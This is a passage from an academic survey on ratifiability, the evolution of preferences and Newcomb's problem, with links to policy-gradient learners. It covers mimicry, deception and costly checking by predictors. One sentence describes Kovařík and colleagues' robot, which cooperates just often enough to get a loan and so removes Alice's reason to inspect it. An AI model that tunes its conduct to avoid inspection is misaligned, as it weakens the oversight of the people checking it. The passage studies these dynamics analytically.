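Settling at an unratifiable policy is a defect only if rational choices must be ratifiable, which philosophers dispute. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, the requirement became popular among causal decision theorists in the early 1980s as a response to apparent counterexamples. He describes a choice between a white box and a black box. The agent thinks there is an even chance that the white box holds a million dollars, far more than the black box could hold, so standard causal decision theory recommends the white box. But choosing it would reveal that the predictor has almost certainly put $1 in the white box and $1,000 in the black one. On this view, a rational agent should take that information into account before choosing.

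In a related case from the philosopher Andy Egan, an assassin is considering whether to pull the trigger, knowing that people who do so tend to have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Egan argues that causal decision theory wrongly ignores this evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that versions of the theory with a ratifiability test don't ignore it, because they evaluate each option on the assumption that the agent takes it.

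Skyrms proves that if someone knows she will maximize expected utility, with the states of the world held fixed, and knows how she will break ties, then she must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. This makes ratifiability look less like an extra rule. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, so such a person is certain from the start that she will two-box, and she never faces a conflict between her evidence and the dominance argument.

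This argument works only if some act is ratifiable. Skyrms's Mean Demon charges 50 if it correctly predicts the first act and 100 if it correctly predicts the second. Neither act is ratifiable, and nobody can have the self-knowledge that the argument assumes in this case. An agent who doesn't know how she will break ties can still know that she will maximize, but only if she gives the first act a probability of exactly two thirds. Both learning rules would settle on that mixture if the demon made its prediction by sampling from their policy.

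A defender of ratifiability can allow randomizing, which gives the person in Damascus a ratifiable option. Skyrms warns that this isn't always available, because its drawbacks might outweigh its benefits or the demon might predict the outcome. He suggests that someone who sees that a problem has no ratifiable act "may as well forget about ratifiability" and take the act with the highest current expected utility, even while expecting to regret it. The encyclopedia treats problems with no ratifiable option, and problems with several, as open questions for causal decision theory.

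The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce argue that in some of these problems rational deliberation ends with a probability for each option instead of a single choice. The agent may then regret whichever option it takes. Arntzenius counts this regret against the option's rationality, but Joyce does not. Arif Ahmed, Ralph Wedgwood and others reply that deliberation ought to end in a choice. A softmax learner resembles the agent Arntzenius and Joyce describe, as it can settle on probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and sample its action from them.

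Some philosophers model deliberation as a process that moves toward whichever act currently looks better. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) examines such a model, which Skyrms proposed for an evidential deliberator in Newcomb's problem. As she becomes more certain of what she will do, her choice gives her less evidence about the prediction. With Nozick's prizes, one-boxing looks better only while it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001.

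The model has two stable endpoints. At one, she is certain that she will two-box. At the other, she is only nearly certain that she will one-box, because the two acts look equally good there. Which one she reaches depends on where she starts, as in the coordination game. Huttegger objects that she shouldn't stop thinking merely because the acts are tied, since she may still learn more about her own inclinations. If she continues until her choice gives her no evidence about the box, she ends up two-boxing wherever she started. He accepts that the argument doesn't cover people who expect not to be fully effective as agents.

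Another response is to measure how ratifiable an option is. J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett suggest assuming that the agent takes the option, then calculating how much better it would be than its rival. In the coordination game, a scores 2 and b scores 1, so this graded test favors a, the better convention, while the plain test allows both. In Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 5, two-boxing scores 5 and one-boxing scores −5.

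But Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects that this approach conflicts with the platitude that people may always knowingly choose their best option. In the coordination game, for example, someone who is sure she will choose b is also sure the other side expects b. She knows she will get 1 from b and would get nothing from a, yet under the graded test she should choose a.

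Researchers also disagree about the benefits of the plain test. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, considers cases where looking at free evidence is itself a bad sign about the world. Orthodox causal and evidential decision theory can both forbid looking in these cases. He argues that, under plausible assumptions, a minimal form of causal decision theory with a ratifiability requirement does better.

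In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the only ratifiable policy is the worst one, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use ratifiability to choose a policy. A defender can answer that ratifiability tests whether someone who already follows a policy, and can't change what the opponent will do, has a reason to depart from it, and was never meant to rank policies. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that a decision should be compared with rival decisions, because a decision and the act it selects can have different consequences. The encyclopedia's example is a flooded road, where driving through would save time but deciding to drive through might leave the car stranded. When a predictor reads the policy, J is the value of the decision and q is the value of the act.

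## Does natural selection favour one-boxers when dispositions can be observed?

Natural selection can favour a disposition even if every act that expresses it lowers the individual's payoff. Like the genetic algorithm described earlier, it copies whole individuals according to how well they did, including any gains from others recognizing their disposition. Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) summarizes it as a loop in which preferences shape behaviour, behaviour determines fitness, and fitness determines which preferences spread. Fitness here is a material payoff, such as money or food, and may differ from what the individual wants. Someone who hates cheating may be happy to turn down a dishonest $5, but their fitness is still $5 lower.

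*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) explains that behaviour and preferences change on different timescales. In the short run, preferences are fixed, and people reach an equilibrium in which each does best by their own preferences given what the others do. In the long run, preferences that bring high material payoffs become more common. An unselfish preference usually lowers its owner's payoff directly, by changing what the owner does. If others can observe the preference, their reactions also affect the owner's payoff, and this indirect effect can be positive. In the 10/0/15/5 version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a direct effect of −5 and an indirect effect of +10.

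### Predictors who can see a person's type

*An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) applies this approach to two populations, predictors and "predictees", whose members meet at random. A predictor observes the predictee's type and so can predict the choice. The two types of predictee calculate expected utility differently. One uses the Backtracking Principle, which accounts for the predictee's own predictability, and takes one box. The other uses the Disconnection Principle, which ignores predictability, and takes both.

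With the 10/0/15/5 payoffs, a backtracker compares 10 for one-boxing with 5 for two-boxing. Someone who uses the Disconnection Principle holds the prediction fixed, so two-boxing looks better by 5.

Albert and Heiner conclude that, given predictability, evolution favours the Backtracking Principle. With the same payoffs, this could happen quickly if each type's numbers grow in proportion to its payoff, a standard assumption called the replicator dynamic in biology and economics. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, point out that this dynamic can also describe imitation, where newcomers copy a mentor and successful people are more likely to be chosen as mentors. If predictors always read the type correctly and fill the box only for one-boxers, one-boxers earn 10 and two-boxers 5. The ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers then doubles each generation, so one-boxers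 go from 1% of the predictees to 56% after seven generations and 91% after ten.

The result reverses if predictors know only the share of one-boxers, x, and fill the box with probability x for everyone. One-boxers then earn 10x and two-boxers earn 5 + 10x. Even if 99% of predictees start as one-boxers, one-boxers are a minority after 11 generations. If predictors instead read each person's type correctly with a fixed probability above 75%, one-boxers spread. One-boxing becomes the best policy at the same threshold, because selection compares the average payoffs of whole dispositions.

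Albert and Heiner also give an explicit causal analysis, which they say proves that their result needs no unusual causal assumptions. In this example it needs none, because a person's type exists before the prediction. The type influences what the predictor observes, and so what goes in the box, and it also influences what the person later chooses. The choice itself has no effect on the box. Selection needs only the correlation between choice and contents that the type produces. A two-boxer can accept all of this and still deny that the Backtracking Principle is the rational one.

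Selection on payoffs in this game also can't distinguish a way of reasoning from a taste. Suppose someone uses the Disconnection Principle but feels a discomfort worth 6 when taking the second box. That person one-boxes, earns 10 and spreads as fast as a backtracker. Selection can separate the two types only when they face several kinds of game. *Smart Transformations* (2015) proposes this sort of comparison, scoring general ways of conceiving of payoffs by their average results over many games. For example, suppose half of all predictors can see a person's type and the other half fill the box at random. A backtracker who can tell which kind of predictor it faces takes one box from the first kind and two from the second. The person with the discomfort takes one box from both, and earns 2.5 less on average.

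### Blushing, guilt and constrained maximizers

The economist Robert Frank had already applied similar reasoning to emotions. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) observes that being known as someone who blushes when lying can be a great advantage where trust matters, even though the blush itself is embarrassing. He models how tastes could emerge because they solve commitment problems, in which people need to bind themselves to actions that will later look unattractive. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) describes Frank's later account in *Passions Within Reason*, in which guilt stops people from cheating when they would benefit from it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so.

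David Gauthier argues that it benefits people to be disposed to cooperate with like-minded people. He calls someone with this disposition a constrained maximizer, and someone who does whatever benefits them most at each choice a straightforward maximizer. His argument concerns which disposition a rational person would choose, not which one evolves. He assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can guess their disposition with better than chance accuracy, but not perfectly.

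How accurate the guesses have to be depends on how common constrained maximizers are. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. Let h be the share of constrained maximizers. Two of them recognize each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for a fellow cooperator with probability q, and is then exploited. The average payoffs are

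constrained: 1 + 2ph − q(1 − h)

straightforward: 1 + 4qh

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, constrained maximizers do better when they make up more than a fifth of the population. Below that share, they meet each other too rarely to make up for being exploited. One-boxers don't have this problem, because their benefit comes from predictors and doesn't depend on how many other one-boxers there are.

The economist Ken Binmore is unconvinced by either version. Binmore (2006) traces the idea that people reliably signal their dispositions from Frank's book back to Gauthier's, and complains that its supporters keep reviving arguments he thought had been refuted. If he is right, constrained maximizers would trust a straightforward maximizer almost as often as they trust each other, so q would be close to p. Straightforward maximizers would then win at any h, as they do whenever q is at least half of p.

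### What changes when preferences are hidden

Several economists have proved more general results about observability. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) assume a very large population whose members meet at random to play a symmetric two-player game. Players can have any preferences over the outcomes, and each sees the other's preferences with probability p. A population counts as stable if small groups of newcomers can't do better than the residents.

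They find that when all players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning no other outcome has a higher total payoff. When none can, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with its material payoffs, so no player could earn more by changing only their own action.

Guilt in the prisoner's dilemma illustrates how selection can depend on whether preferences are visible. Suppose a person feels guilt worth 3 when she defects against a cooperator, so that the 5 she earns feels like 2. She then prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector. If preferences are visible, people who feel guilt can cooperate with each other and earn 3, and they defect against the guiltless, who earn 1. If preferences are hidden and nearly everyone feels guilt, they all expect cooperation and cooperate. A guiltless newcomer earns 5 from each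 of them, so the guiltless spread until everyone defects.

If the other player detects a guiltless newcomer with probability p, between 0 and 1, the newcomer earns 1 when detected and 5 otherwise, for an average of 5 − 4p. This is less than the residents' 3 only if p is above one half.

Visible guilt of 3 keeps out newcomers who feel no guilt, but not all newcomers. Suppose a newcomer is indifferent between all outcomes and cooperates half the time. A guilty person who can see this gets 1.5 from cooperating. Defecting is also worth 1.5 to her, the average of 2 and 1, so she is willing to cooperate. If she does, the newcomer earns 4, more than the residents. Guilt of exactly 2 prevents this, because cooperating is then a best reply only to someone who is certain to cooperate. As with the predictor that fills the box at a cutoff, an agent that just meets a lenient standard does better than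 one that exceeds it. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's stability test is demanding because it allows newcomers with any preferences.

Their results mostly survive small changes in observability, at least when players don't randomize. But an inefficient equilibrium that is stable when players can't see each other's preferences can become unstable as soon as there is any chance that they can. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that this depends on the original assumption that a signal, when it arrives, fully reveals the opponent's preferences. If the signal is almost uninformative instead, every strict Nash equilibrium (one where any change of action would leave the player worse off) remains stable, however often the signal arrives.

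Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) model people who meet at random in groups that are small compared with the population and who know nothing about each other's preferences. Under these conditions, selection favours people who care only about their own material payoff, because an unselfish preference can't change anyone else's behaviour and only lowers the material payoff of the person who has it.

All these models have a single population, whereas in Newcomb's problem predictors and the agents they predict have different roles. This matters because the usual argument for efficiency involves newcomers who do well by cooperating with each other, and one-boxers never play each other. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extends the approach of Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya to matches between separate populations, and derives conditions for stability with full observation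 and with no observation.

### A small distortion usually pays

Pure selfishness is rarely stable when others can see a player's preferences. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove in *What to Maximize if You Must* that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences away from its material payoff, some amount of distortion raises that payoff. They assume that the amount can vary continuously and that types with higher payoffs grow at the expense of others, so the population doesn't converge to selfish payoff maximization.

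The reason is a short calculation. Let x be the player's action, y the rival's action, and τ the size of the distortion. The material payoff π changes with τ at the rate

dπ/dτ = (∂π/∂x)(dx/dτ) + (∂π/∂y)(dy/dτ)

A selfish player has already chosen the best x, so ∂π/∂x is zero at τ = 0 and the player loses almost nothing from a small distortion. The remaining term, the effect of the rival's reaction, is almost never exactly zero. If it is negative, a distortion in the opposite direction helps.

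Suppose two firms sell the same product. They produce x and y units at no cost, and the price is 12 − x − y. If each firm cares only about its own profit, both produce 4 and earn 16. Now suppose the first firm's manager values each unit of output as if it brought in an extra τ.

| Manager's taste for output, τ | Profit if the rival knows | Profit if the rival doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
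| 1 | 17.1 | 15.75 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.75 |
| 6 | 16 | 7 |

A rival that knows about the taste cuts its own output. The firm's profit is highest at τ = 3, where it produces 6, the amount it would choose if it could commit to its output first. A rival that doesn't know keeps producing 4, so the taste only makes the firm produce too much.

But if both firms' tastes evolve, they settle at τ = 2.4, and each firm earns 11.5, less than the 16 it earned when both were selfish. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya find that stable outcomes are efficient when preferences are visible, but they allow all preferences, whereas Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel follow one kind of distortion at a time. Managers who behaved like everyone else toward ordinary rivals, but produced only 3 when they met each other, would earn 18 in those meetings and spread. No value of τ produces that behaviour. Visible preferences can therefore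 leave everyone better or worse off than selfishness would, depending on which preferences are possible. A companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), characterizes the mix of preferences that a population approaches in the long run. It applies the method to overconfidence and to preferences that depend on other people's payoffs, and shows how to adapt it when people observe preferences only imperfectly.

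### Secret handshakes and mimics

In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson described how newcomers could recognize each other by a signal that residents ignore, and cooperate among themselves while treating everyone else as the residents do. This "secret handshake" works well in the coordination game from the last section, where two players each get 2 if both play *a* and 1 if both play *b*. If everyone plays *b*, newcomers who play *b* with residents and *a* with each other get slightly more than 1 on average, so they spread. Faking the signal doesn't help, because a faker who plays *b* gets nothing from those who play *a*. The handshake can still fail, for instance if residents already use every available signal.

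Fakers benefit in the prisoner's dilemma. Handshakers can invade a population of defectors because they earn 3 from each other. But someone who gives the handshake and then defects earns 5 from each handshaker, so fakers spread and the handshake no longer predicts cooperation. The economist Larry Samuelson raised this objection to the indirect evolutionary approach in 2001, and it applies to both blushing and one-boxing. Someone who looks like a one-boxer but takes both boxes earns 15, while an honest one-boxer earns 10. Robson and Samuelson later wrote, in a passage that Heller and Mohlin quote, "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible". They argued that a complete model would have to explain how signals and people's reactions to them evolve along with preferences.

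### When checking costs something

Frank's response to mimicry relies on the effort needed to detect it. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* outlines his argument. If honest people could identify each other without effort, they would deal only with each other and defectors would die out. Because detection takes effort, defectors can exploit some cooperators, and the two types coexist. Defecting is an advantage while defectors are rare, because most people don't bother to check, but people check more as defectors become common, and the advantage disappears.

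The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem if predictors have something at stake. Suppose a predictor gains 2 when it fills the box for a one-boxer, loses 6 when it fills the box for a two-boxer, and gets 0 when it leaves the box empty. It can learn the person's type by paying 1. The person's payoffs are 10, 0, 15 and 5 as before. If the share of one-boxers is x, a predictor can expect:

| What the predictor does | Expected gain | When it is best |
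|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box empty without checking | 0 | x below 1/2 |
| Checks, and fills the box for one-boxers | 2x − 1 | x between 1/2 and 5/6 |
| Fills the box without checking | 8x − 6 | x above 5/6 |

One-boxers lose 5 relative to two-boxers whenever the predictor doesn't check, and gain 5 whenever it does. They therefore spread only if more than half of the predictors check. Assume predictors adjust quickly, so that they always do what is best given the current share of one-boxers. If one-boxers start as less than half the population, predictors leave every box empty and one-boxers disappear. If they start at 60%, all predictors check, and one-boxers spread until they reach 5/6. Above 5/6, predictors stop checking, and two-boxers start to spread again.

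The population settles at 83% one-boxers and 17% two-boxers. Half of the predictors check an agent's disposition, and the other half fill the box without checking. One-boxers always find a full box and earn 10. Two-boxers earn 5 from a predictor that checks and 15 from one that doesn't, for the same average of 10, so neither type grows.

| Cost of checking | One-boxers spread if they start above | Stable share of one-boxers |
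|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 95.8% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 91.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 83.3% |
| 1.4 | 70% | 76.7% |
| more than 1.5 | never | 0% |

Reducing the payoff predictors give up to check makes it easier for one-boxers to get started and leaves fewer two-boxers at the end, but some two-boxers survive as long as predictors give up anything. If predictors must give up more than 1.5, checking is never worthwhile, and one-boxers die out from any starting share.

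The mixture depends on two assumptions. The first is that predictors adapt faster than predictees. If both adapt at about the same speed, the shares can circle around the mixture without settling. The second is that everyone either always one-boxes or always two-boxes. If someone one-boxes 80% of the time, filling the box for them still gains the predictor 0.4 on average, so a predictor that checks would fill it. That person earns 11, so their disposition spreads. As such people replace the others, checking gives predictors less and less useful information, and once predictors stop checking, two-boxers take over. Similarly, Kovařík and colleagues' robot cooperates just often enough to get the loan, which removes Alice's reason to inspect it.

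### Deception that evolves with preferences

In the example above, checking always reveals the truth. Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve too. In their model, each person has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. When two people of different levels meet, the one with the higher level may deceive the other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If deception fails, or if the two have the same level, each sees the other's preferences and they play an equilibrium.

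Heller and Mohlin prove that for almost all games, any stable population must play efficiently in every match, even when deception is easy. Suppose people with the same level of sophistication and the same preferences play inefficiently with each other. Newcomers with that level and those preferences could play efficiently among themselves and otherwise behave as the residents do, so they would spread. This is the secret handshake again, with preferences as the signal, and it works because people of equal sophistication can't deceive each other.

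Cheap deception can prevent any population from being stable. Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the lowest ratio, over all levels, of a level's cost to its chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level. In games where players can punish a defector, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the most that a player could gain by deviating from it is smaller than this cost. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting against a cooperator gains 5 − 3 = 2. Suppose the levels are as follows, and levels above the fourth are too expensive to matter:

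| Level | Cost | Chance of deceiving the lowest level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.33 |

A deceiver at level 4 gains an extra 2 in at most 90% of its matches, or 1.8 on average, but the ability lowers its payoff by 2.1. The effective cost is 2.1/0.9, or 2.33, which exceeds the gain of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable, and everyone stays at the lowest level. If level 4 lowered payoffs by only 1.5, the effective cost would be 1.67 and deceivers could invade. Universal defection wouldn't be stable either, because it is inefficient, so this game would then have no stable population.

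These results depend on the assumption of full observation in matches where deception fails. Heller and Mohlin call this assumption critical and analyse partial observation as an extension. Deception is also unusually powerful in their model, since victims never learn to distrust a convincing story. Heller and Mohlin expect weaker deception to give sophisticated people less of an advantage, so the model's stable populations should remain stable.

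Sophisticated and simple people can coexist in some special games that the theorem doesn't cover. For ordinary rock-paper-scissors, Heller and Mohlin construct a stable population with several levels of sophistication. People at the same level play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability against each other. People at higher levels beat those at lower ones, but their greater sophistication reduces their fitness by as much as they gain from winning.

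The size of the temptation matters in Newcomb's problem too. Suppose a two-boxer can imitate a one-boxer at no cost and fools the predictor with probability q, while honest one-boxers always find a full box. If the large prize is 10 and the small prize is 5, the mimic earns 5 + 10q on average and beats the honest one-boxer's 10 when q is above one half. With Nozick's prizes, the mimic earns $1,000 + $1,000,000q, so it must fool the predictor more than 99.9% of the time to do better. A more skilled mimic, like Heller and Mohlin's deceivers, would know when it had failed and then take only one box. It could profit from even a small chance of success, unless the ability cost more than q times the small prize.

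## What does selection favour when like types meet more often?

Cooperators can do well even if nobody can recognize them, as long as they meet each other more often than they would by chance. Relatives are the standard example. A cooperator's sister has probably inherited or learned the same habits, so the two often help each other even if neither knows what the other will do.

Biologists describe competition between types with the replicator equation. Let x_i be the share of the population that belongs to type i, f_i the average payoff of that type (its fitness), and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population. Then

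dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

Under the replicator equation, types that do better than average grow as a share of the population, and types that do worse shrink. When a softmax policy takes small steps along the natural policy gradient and uses the standard estimator, as one of the learners discussed earlier does, the probability of each action changes at the rate π(a)(q(a) − J). This is the replicator equation with actions in place of types. So if the members of a population meet at random, their shares change in the same way as a learner's action probabilities do when a predictor samples its policy. With the 10/0/15/5 payoffs, both the population and the learner move toward two-boxing.

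### Fitness when partners are not random

In a prisoner's dilemma where a cooperator gives up 1 so that its partner gains 3, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets −1.

When partners meet at random, everyone has the same chance x of meeting a cooperator, where x is the share of cooperators in the population. Each type's fitness is the average of its payoffs weighted by the population shares, f_i = Σ_j x_j M(i,j). Cooperators average 3x − 1 and defectors 3x, so defectors take over.

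If partners don't meet at random, the shares are the wrong weights. The right ones are the probabilities of meeting each type given one's own:

f_i = Σ_j P(j|i) M(i,j)

A simple model of like types meeting more often has one parameter, the assortment r. With probability r a player meets its own type, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population. The table shows what happens when a tenth of the population cooperates.

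| Assortment r | Cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator | Defector's chance of meeting a cooperator | Fitness of cooperators | Fitness of defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.08 | −0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The difference between the last two columns is always 3r − 1, whatever the share of cooperators. Cooperation spreads when 3r exceeds 1.

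Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, pointed out that the formula with conditional probabilities has the same form as expected utility in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the form used in evidential decision theory. The type takes the place of the act, and the partner's type takes the place of the unknown state of the world. The formula for random matching resembles Leonard Savage's older theory, in which the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act.

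In this game a player's cooperation doesn't cause the partner to cooperate, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the partner does. A causal decision theorist would therefore defect at every r, even against an identical twin. Skyrms showed that selection with correlated partners can still favour a strictly dominated strategy, and that under perfect correlation it must favour whichever strategy does strictly best against itself.

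The threshold also matches the one in Newcomb's problem, where an evidential agent takes one box if the extra chance of a full box exceeds the small prize divided by the large one. Here r is a cooperator's extra chance of meeting another cooperator, and 1/3 is the payoff a cooperator gives up divided by the payoff its partner gains. Only the formulas match, since members of the population don't have to calculate or believe anything, and the probabilities are frequencies of meetings.

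### Ratifiability in a population

Skyrms also adapted Jeffrey's ratifiability test to populations. Roughly, a strategy passes if it does better than average in every population where almost everyone plays it. The nearly uniform population takes the place of Jeffrey's agent who is nearly certain of their own choice.

The two tests can disagree. At r = 0.5, suppose nearly everyone cooperates and earns about 2. A rare defector meets another defector half the time and a cooperator the other half, so it earns 1.5 and its type shrinks. Cooperation therefore passes the population test, where a defector's chances of meeting each type differ from a cooperator's. It fails Jeffrey's test, where a person considering defection holds fixed the probability that her partner cooperates, so defecting earns her 1 more.

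Assortment can also remove a bad convention. In the earlier coordination game, players get 2 for matching on a and 1 for matching on b, and under random matching either convention resists invasion by rare players of the other. With assortment r, a rare player of a in a population of b players gets 2r on average, while the b players get 1. Once r is above one half, b no longer resists invasion.

### Hamilton's rule

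The biologist William Hamilton gave the best-known account of altruism between relatives in 1964. Under his rule, an altruistic trait spreads when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the altruist and the relative, b is the benefit to the relative, and c is the cost to the altruist. With b = 3 and c = 1, the trait spreads when r > 1/3.

Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, derives the rule by starting from random matching and adding a correction for each type. If r = 0.5 and one individual in ten is a cooperator, cooperators would earn −0.70 under random matching, but their chance of meeting a cooperator is 0.55 instead of 0.10, which adds 0.45 × 3 = 1.35. Defectors would earn 0.30, but their chance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, which subtracts 0.15. Together, the corrections raise cooperators' payoff relative to defectors' by 1.5, which exceeds the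 cost of cooperating, 1. In general, this relative gain is the benefit multiplied by P(C|C) − P(C|D), the difference between a cooperator's and a defector's chance of meeting a cooperator. For the rule to hold, r must be this difference.

A common shortcut is to add to each payoff the partner's payoff multiplied by r. Hamilton himself described it in 1971, and Skyrms shows how it can go wrong. Suppose clones play a game in which two defectors get 2 each, two cooperators get 3 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 and leaves the cooperator 1. For clones r is 1, so the shortcut adds the partner's whole payoff:

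| | Partner defects | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 2 + 2 = 4 | 7 + 1 = 8 |
| Cooperate | 1 + 7 = 8 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

Clones always meet their own type, so cooperators earn 3, defectors earn 2, and cooperation takes over. In an ordinary game with the same payoff table, the population would settle at a stable mixture with two thirds cooperators.

The shortcut fails here because the gain from defecting depends on what the partner does. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, note that Hamilton's derivation assumed additive costs and benefits. The rule also has an exact version for other payoffs, given suitable definitions of cost and benefit. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, distinguish a general version that is always true, an approximate version that requires weak selection, and a special version that requires further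 restrictive assumptions. The general version's costs and benefits can change as the population changes, which limits its use for prediction.

### Where assortment comes from

The economist Theodore Bergstrom calls the difference P(C|C) − P(C|D) the index of assortativity. His *Evolution of Social Behavior* (2002) shows that the index is one half for full siblings if each child copies one parent at random and parents don't choose each other by type. Two siblings copy the same parent half the time and are then alike. The rest of the time they copy different parents, and their types are independent. The index is a quarter for half siblings and an eighth for first cousins, so among these relatives selection favours giving a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1 only between full siblings.

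Besides families, colonies can bring like types together. In Bergstrom's account of a model by the biologist John Maynard Smith, two mice chosen at random found a colony in each haystack every year. If one is aggressive and the other timid, the aggressive mouse's descendants eliminate the timid ones, so by harvest every mouse lives only with its own type. A colony founded by two timid mice ends the season with 1 + K times as many mice as a colony of aggressive mice. Timid mice spread if their share of the population is above 1/K, which is possible only if K is greater than 1.

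The index can also change with the share of cooperators in the population. Suppose people carry labels that are right 90% of the time, and everyone pairs with someone who has the same label. If half the population cooperates, the index is 0.64. At 1% or 99% cooperators it is only 0.07, because when one type is rare, most people with its label are mislabelled members of the other type. For a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, cooperators spread if they start above 7.6%, and their share settles at about 92%. Outside that range, the index is too low for cooperation to do better than defection. Bergstrom finds the same pattern in general, with an index of zero at both extremes and one stable mixture.

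### The preference that resists invasion

So far each type has followed a fixed strategy. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, let preferences evolve instead, with assortative matching and with each person's preferences hidden from the partner. They find that selection favours a mixture of selfishness and morality. Let π(x,y) be the material payoff from playing strategy x against y. The favoured preference is

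u(x,y) = (1 − κ) π(x,y) + κ π(x,x)

where κ, the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. The first part is the person's own payoff. The second is what she would get if the other person acted as she does, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's categorical imperative. They call a person with this preference *homo moralis*, and prove that the degree of morality that resists invasion equals the index of assortativity when newcomers are rare, κ = σ.

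A rare newcomer cannot do better than the residents. If the residents play x and she plays y, she meets another newcomer with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so her average payoff is (1 − σ)π(y,x) + σπ(y,y). This is the residents' own utility function evaluated at y, and they already play the strategy that maximizes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a person with κ = 0.5 values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1.5 if her partner cooperates. If her partner defects, she values cooperating at 0.5 and defecting at 0. She therefore cooperates in either case.

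The formula connects the evolutionary result to policy gradients. If the partner follows a policy μ, the utility of a policy π is (1 − κ)πᵀMμ + κπᵀMπ. At κ = 0 this utility holds the partner's policy fixed, as action values do, and at κ = 1 it is the expected return J. With the 10/0/15/5 payoffs, the slope of the utility in the probability of one-boxing is 10κ − 5, so a person with this preference one-boxes if κ is above one half.

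In other games the behaviour changes gradually. In the hawk-dove game, two birds contest food worth 2. A hawk takes everything from a dove, two doves share, and two hawks fight and lose 1 each on average. Alger and Weibull's formula for the probability of playing hawk gives these results:

| Degree of morality κ | Probability of playing hawk | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
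| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The standard policy-gradient estimator would settle at the policy in the first row, and the full gradient would approach the one in the last.

The theorem assumes a very large population whose members meet in pairs and have no control over whom they meet. The game must be symmetric, or each person must be equally likely to play either role. Everyone has correct beliefs about how common each type is and plays an equilibrium given those beliefs. The preference must also have a single best reply to its own equilibrium strategy, and it resists only newcomers who behave differently. Alger and Weibull also show that newcomers can invade any population whose preference leads to a single strategy that *homo moralis* with κ = σ would not play, provided that the possible types include someone committed to each strategy. A selfish population is safe from these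 newcomers when selfish people already behave as *homo moralis* would. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, selfish people defect, and so does *homo moralis* when σ is below a third.

*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the central theorem along with a repair, and shows that the theorem fails if people can play mixed equilibria or coordinate on asymmetric ones. With mixed equilibria, people with any stable preference behave like ordinary altruists, who put some weight on the other person's payoff. Altruists and *Homo moralis* behave the same way in the prisoner's dilemma above but not in the coordination game. If the partner is sure to choose b, an altruist also chooses b, because a would leave both with nothing, whereas *Homo moralis* with κ above one half chooses a.

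### Average fitness can fall

It is tempting to read the replicator equation as a search for the highest average payoff, but average payoff can fall throughout. Its rate of change has two parts:

df̄/dt = Σ_i x_i (f_i − f̄)² + Σ_i x_i (df_i/dt)

The change in average fitness has two parts. The first is the variance of fitness between types, which is never negative because fitter types become more common. The second is the change in each type's own fitness as its surroundings change. In the prisoner's dilemma with random matching, where x is the share of cooperators, the first part is x(1 − x) and the second is −3x(1 − x), because each lost cooperator lowers someone's payoff by 3. The average payoff, 2x, therefore falls until it reaches zero.

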